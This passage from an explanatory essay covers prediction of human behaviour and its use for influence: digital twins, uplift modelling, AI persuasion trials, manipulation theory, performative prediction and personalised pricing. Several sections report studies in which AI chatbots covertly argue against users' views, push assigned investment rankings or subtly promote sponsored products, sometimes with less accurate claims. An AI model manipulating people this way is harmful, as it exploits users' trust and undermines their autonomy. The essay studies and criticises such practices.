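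The two approaches raise different problems of consent, and Huxiu reports no consent terms for either company. An interviewee can agree to be simulated, but clients can later ask her twin questions that nobody had thought of when she agreed. The GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed, which is hard to reconcile with a model that can be asked anything. In a population built from licensed data, a simulated person may not correspond to anyone real. If so, nobody can ask to see the simulation or withdraw from it, even if a company uses it to set the terms it offers to similar people. Mühlhoff's theory covers this case much better than individual consent does.

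Academic researchers have relied on restricted access. An earlier version of Park and colleagues' paper offered open access to combined results on fixed tasks, but required a review before researchers could get individual twins' answers to new questions. Stanford HAI recommended monitoring and consent mechanisms, because twins hold sensitive data and can imitate real people. It also warned that someone could damage a person's reputation by passing off a twin's answer as the person's own. Lermen and colleagues didn't publish their agent or its exact prompts, and Staab and colleagues released invented examples instead of the Reddit profiles. Zaman and Garimella asked their Indian participants about caste but chose not to test whether a model could infer it.

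Such limits are voluntary, and practice varies. Peng and colleagues built their twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset, so anyone can build a twin of any of its participants.

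## Does being predictable make a person easier to influence?

Many organisations that predict people's behaviour also want to change it, for example to sell them something or win their votes. Accurate predictions are of only limited help with this, because knowing what someone will do is different from knowing what would make them do something else. In most trials so far, personal data has made messages only slightly more persuasive, if at all.

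### Predicting behaviour and predicting effects

Suppose a magazine is deciding which subscribers to phone before their subscriptions run out, and a model predicts each subscriber's chance of renewing without a call.

| Subscriber | Model's forecast | Chance of renewing without a call | Chance with a call | Effect of the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 90% | 90% | 98% | +8 points |
| Beth | 90% | 90% | 82% | –8 points |
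| Carla | 10% | 10% | 18% | +8 points |
| Dan | 10% | 10% | 2% | –8 points |

The forecasts are perfect but useless for deciding whom to call. Amir and Beth have the same forecast but react to a call in opposite ways, perhaps because it reminds Beth that she never reads the magazine. Calling the two people with the lowest forecasts changes nothing on average, and neither does calling everyone.

The magazine needs an estimate of the effect of a call on people with a given record:

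τ(x) = E[Y(1) – Y(0) | X = x]

Here Y(1) is the outcome with the call, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and X is the person's record. Nobody sees both outcomes for the same person, so a log of past renewals doesn't show what difference a call made. The usual solution is to choose at random whom to call and compare similar people who did and didn't get a call.

In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) analysed a trial in which New York community colleges sent randomly chosen students reminders to renew their applications for financial aid. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43%. The researchers then estimated what would have happened if the colleges had sent reminders to only half of the students.

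| Who gets a reminder | Share applying on time |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% |
| The half least likely to apply | 38.5% |
| A random half | about 40% |
| The half with the largest estimated effects | 41.2% |

Texting reminders to the students who seemed to need help most worked less well than texting students chosen at random, because a reminder was unlikely to change the mind of a student who was very unlikely to apply. The reminders worked best on students who were neither very likely nor very unlikely to apply.

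A simple model that fitted these data well assumes that a reminder adds a fixed amount β to the logarithm of a student's odds of applying. If p is the student's chance of applying without a reminder, a small β raises it by about β × p(1 – p). With β = 0.25, a student at 50% gains about six points, while a student at 5% or 95% gains only about one. The quantity p(1 – p) also measures how uncertain the student's choice is. Where this model holds, a weak push has the largest effect on the people whose behaviour is hardest to predict, so highly predictable people can be harder to influence.

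### Steering players in laboratory games

A prediction model is more useful for influencing people if it has learned how they respond to different events. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a neural network to predict a player's next choice in a game from earlier choices and their results, using records of people playing. They then used the network as a simulated player, trained a second program to steer it towards a chosen goal, and tested that program on new people.

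In the first game, 157 players repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The program controlled when choosing each square would earn a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. Players still chose the program's target square 70% of the time.

In the second game, players had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The program raised the average number of mistakes over 350 rounds from 9.5 to 11.7 by arranging the order of the symbols. The third was a trust game in which players invested money with the program, which set how much to return. One version of the program, designed to earn as much as possible, earned more than a partner that returned random amounts. Another version, designed to equalise earnings, reduced the gap between the two sides.

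Dezfouli called the implications "potentially quite staggering" in a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where he worked. The experiments show that a model of human choice can be used to steer people, but the program controlled the rewards or symbols that players received, which few advertisers can do. It also relied heavily on knowledge of people in general, and in the second game it had no information about the individual player.

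The training data also help explain the result. For the trust game, the researchers first recorded 232 people playing with a partner that returned random amounts. This was in effect a randomised experiment, so the network could learn how repayments affect later investments.

### How much personal data adds to a message

Political persuasion is the most thoroughly tested case. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 up to nine demographic and political facts about a reader and had it write a short message on one of four issues. Compared with a control group, messages that matched the reader's real attributes shifted opinion by 4.83 percentage points, messages based on false attributes by 3.12, and an untargeted message by 6.20. The accurately targeted messages did not differ significantly from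 either of the others, and giving GPT-4 more facts made no clear difference to how persuasive its messages were.

Personalisation may still work. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stressed that they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and that they expected other experiments to find an advantage for personalisation.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to find a large advantage for GPT-4 when it had personal facts about the people it debated. In the experiment, 900 people debated online with either GPT-4 or another person, and some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. The odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent's side were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these facts than when it was a human without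 them.

That comparison changes both the debater and the information. The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from –2.9% to +127.6%, so the experiment was too small to show whether the benefit is large or zero.

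In the experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They measured how much various changes increased the average shift in opinion.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Using personal data | 0.43 |
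| Using a model trained with ten times the computation | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts changes in belief (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a short message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

Telling the model to focus on information increased persuasion about five times as much as giving it personal data, and it required no knowledge of the listener. The fourth row comes from a model that learned from more than 56,000 conversations to predict which replies tend to change people's minds. Giving this model personal data as well added less than a point. The changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

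The gain from personalisation was small even when Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of the models the participant's current opinion and their own explanation of it, as well as demographic facts. Demographic facts alone may be a weak test of personalisation, since they hardly helped Park and colleagues' digital twins to predict survey answers. A person's opinion and their reasons for it are much more relevant than age or sex. Nobody has yet run a trial of this size with years of messages or a two-hour interview.

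### Where personalisation helps

Results outside these experiments vary. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found across four studies that political adverts were slightly but consistently more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. It estimated that matching would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for customised messages over a generic one.

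*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested personalised appeals for donations, which raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalised with false information did consistently worse. An organisation that personalises appeals using uncertain inferences could therefore lose more from the wrong ones than it gains from the right ones.

Personal data had a larger effect on a financial decision. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three similarly attractive shares, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. When it fitted its arguments to the participant's values and circumstances, the proportion who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. The recommendation and evidence were the same with and without personalisation. Matching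 the AI's manner of speaking to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

Personalisation may have helped more with investment choices than in politics because a person's circumstances matter directly to an investment. Someone who needs the money soon has a good reason to care more about risk, while the same political facts may be relevant to almost everyone. Personalisation doesn't always help with practical advice, though. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) gave 407 people a fictional scenario they knew nothing about beforehand, and found that a neutral assistant without personal context was the most persuasive. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI over five days. After the first session, people with a personalised assistant were less willing to take its advice than people with an ordinary one.

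Averages can also hide effects that differ between people, as in the magazine example, where calling everyone achieves nothing. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* makes this point about political advertising. Several studies found no average effect, but one large trial found clear effects in particular groups. Those group effects matter to campaigns that want to discourage only some voters.

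A persuader also needs an opportunity to raise the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a working chatbot and let 3,160 people get used to it for a month. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation shifted other participants' opinions by 0.36. The covert version had few opportunities to persuade, and 40% of the people assigned to it never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics.

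Shopping gives a model more chances to persuade, because the customer has already raised the subject. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested five models that promoted sponsored products in a deliberately subtle way. Depending on the model, people chose a sponsored product 29% to 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

### Predicting which messages will persuade a particular person

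Some researchers now try to predict directly how an individual will react to a message. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, used a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and mark the comments that change their mind. Their system searches a user's earlier posts, writes a short profile suited to the current debate, and predicts whether a comment will change that user's mind. With Llama 3.3 70B making the predictions, the profile raised F1 from 0.33 to 0.47.

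However, AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.68, so the profiles made the model only slightly better at ranking successful comments above unsuccessful ones. Much of the improvement in F1 may come from predicting success at a more suitable rate. With GPT-4o mini, AUC fell slightly. The earlier posts that were most useful also differed between models. On average, two models' lists of the top five had only about one post in common. If those posts revealed something lasting about what persuades their author, we would expect more overlap.

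*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) covers messages meant to help people stop smoking. In the study, 301 young smokers each rated ten messages on five-point scales. Digital twins given a smoker's personal details and seven of their ratings predicted the other three with 45% to 49% accuracy, depending on the question. Methods that did not use the earlier ratings reached at most 39%.

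Part of this advantage probably comes from people's rating habits. Someone who gave top marks to seven messages will probably give top marks to an eighth, but predicting that doesn't help anyone choose the best message for her. The comparison didn't include a baseline that repeats each person's usual rating, which would have shown how much more than that the twins could predict. A high rating also doesn't mean the message will help someone quit.

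Digital twins, which are simulations of individual people, can't easily show which messages work on whom, because they have greatly exaggerated the effects that experiments measured in real people. The most reliable method is still to try different messages on real people, which large platforms can do every day.

### When influence threatens autonomy

Influence can be wrong even if it's weak or fails. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Persuasion offers a person reasons she can examine, and coercion visibly takes away her acceptable alternatives. A manipulated person thinks she is deciding for herself when someone else is directing the decision. Personal data matters on this account because it can reveal weaknesses, such as when someone is lonely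 or short of money.

The experiments raise a difficulty for the emphasis on hiddenness, because telling people about an influence may not be enough to protect them from it. Rahman and colleagues found that participants noticed the personalisation and felt more influenced by it, yet still moved towards the AI's ranking. They didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or more correct. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, likewise found that pop-up warnings didn't remove the advantage of adverts matched to personality.

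A defender of the account could reply that people may notice the personalisation without seeing its aim. The AI in the share experiment would have argued for its assigned ranking whatever the participant needed. A good financial adviser also tailors the explanation to the client, but would change the recommendation if the client's circumstances required it.

In *Hypernudge* (2017), Karen Yeung objects that digital services give companies a kind of control that nobody holds to account. A canteen that puts fruit by the till influences everyone in the same visible way, so customers can notice and complain. A digital service can rearrange the options for each user and keep adjusting them as new data arrive, and users can't easily see what has changed or compare their version with anyone else's. Her objection applies even if the company means well and doesn't exploit a weakness in its users.

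One reply is that every arrangement of options influences people, and an arrangement tailored to one person may serve her better than one designed for the average customer. This argument is convincing when she has chosen the goal, as when a runner asks an app to remind her at the times she is most likely to go out, but it is much weaker when the company has chosen it.

Being predictable doesn't by itself take away anyone's freedom. Friends predict us all the time, and if a friend knows that you will order the fish, you still choose it for your own reasons. But this may not hold for other predictors, because we usually know roughly what our friends know about us, and they usually want what is good for us and normally let us choose.

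A person who knows about a prediction can correct it, ignore it or deliberately act differently, but she cannot do so if it is kept secret. This secrecy does little harm if nobody uses the prediction, but when the prediction affects what she sees or pays, she reacts to the change without knowing its cause.

Being predictable is dangerous when the person who can predict you has interests opposed to yours. A friend who knows that you can't refuse a third drink may suggest going home, while a bar owner who knows it may offer you one. Using predictions against an opponent can still be fair. Chess players study their opponents' past games to beat them, but both players know this and can do the same. A shop that keeps data on a customer has a one-sided advantage, because the customer has no comparable data on the shop.

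The reply fails most clearly when someone acts on the prediction before the person has chosen. If your friend orders the fish for you before you arrive, you can still send it back. But if an algorithm rejects a job applicant because she would probably leave within a year, she never gets the chance to stay. Even if the forecast would have been right, the employer has replaced her decision with its own guess. Rules on automated decisions in Europe and some American states let people challenge some decisions of this kind.

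### Forecasts that change behaviour

Acting on a forecast can also change whether it comes true. If a college predicts that a student will drop out and gives her extra help, she may stay, and the forecast will look wrong. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt gave this problem a mathematical form. Ordinary training assumes that people behave in the same way whichever model is in use. They let the distribution of behaviour, D(θ), depend on the model's parameters θ, so that the expected loss is

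PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

Here z is a person's data and ℓ is the loss on it. Changing the model now affects the loss through both the quality of the predictions and people's behaviour.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a user would watch 20% of the cooking videos an app offers her if its forecasts had no effect. The higher the app's forecast, the more prominently it displays these videos, and the more she comes to like them, so that her actual rate is 0.2 + 0.5 × forecast. If the app first forecasts 20%, she watches 30%. The company retrains the model, which then forecasts 30%, and she watches 35%. With further retraining, the forecast and her actual rate both converge on 40%.

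Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it. They proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and people's behaviour doesn't react too strongly to the model. But a stable model isn't necessarily the best one, even when judged only by its loss. In the example, the 40% forecast is perfectly accurate, but the app has doubled the user's interest in cooking videos.

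A recommender can therefore improve its predictions by making people more predictable. If a user watches 40% of the videos in some category, even the best possible forecast has an average loss of 0.67 per video. If the app pushed her rate down to 10% or up to 90%, the loss would fall to 0.33, although the app would have no more information about her original tastes. Most recommenders are designed to increase clicks or viewing time, not accuracy, but one designed to increase long-term viewing could also do so by changing what people like. Akbulut and colleagues cite several earlier papers on recommenders that shape users' preferences instead of adapting to them.

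High prediction accuracy on a platform's own logs is weak evidence that its users already had fixed tastes, because the logs record how people responded to the options the platform gave them. To separate existing tastes from the platform's influence, a company could show some users a random selection of options and compare their later choices with those of other users.

### Personalised prices

A shop that can predict the most each customer will pay can use that prediction against some of them. Suppose three customers would pay up to $12, $9 and $6 for a product that costs the shop $4. If everyone must pay the same price, the shop earns most by charging $9. Two people buy, the shop makes $10, and the first customer pays $3 less than she was willing to. If the shop knows each person's limit, it can charge them $12, $9 and $6 and make $15. The third customer can now buy the product, which is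 the usual argument for personalised pricing, but the first customer loses her $3 saving.

Here too, the shop needs to predict the effect of price on each customer's chance of buying. Past purchases at one price show that a customer was willing to pay that much, but not how much more she would have paid.

In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, published early findings from an inquiry into companies that supply pricing tools. It reported that the tools could use details such as a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements. The findings did not cover how often shops charged individuals different prices.

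In December 2025 an investigation by Consumer Reports and other groups found that Instacart, a grocery delivery app, was showing shoppers different prices for the same products in the same shops. Instacart said these were random tests that didn't use personal data, and it soon ended them. A seller could still use random price tests to learn which customers will accept a higher price. In January 2026 California's attorney general began asking retailers, grocers and hotels how they use personal data in pricing.

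States have started to pass laws as well. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires many businesses to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Maryland went further in 2026 by restricting the use of personal data to charge individual shoppers more for groceries. New York's notice removes some of the secrecy, but a shopper still has to compare her price with what someone else is offered to find out whether it is higher or lower.
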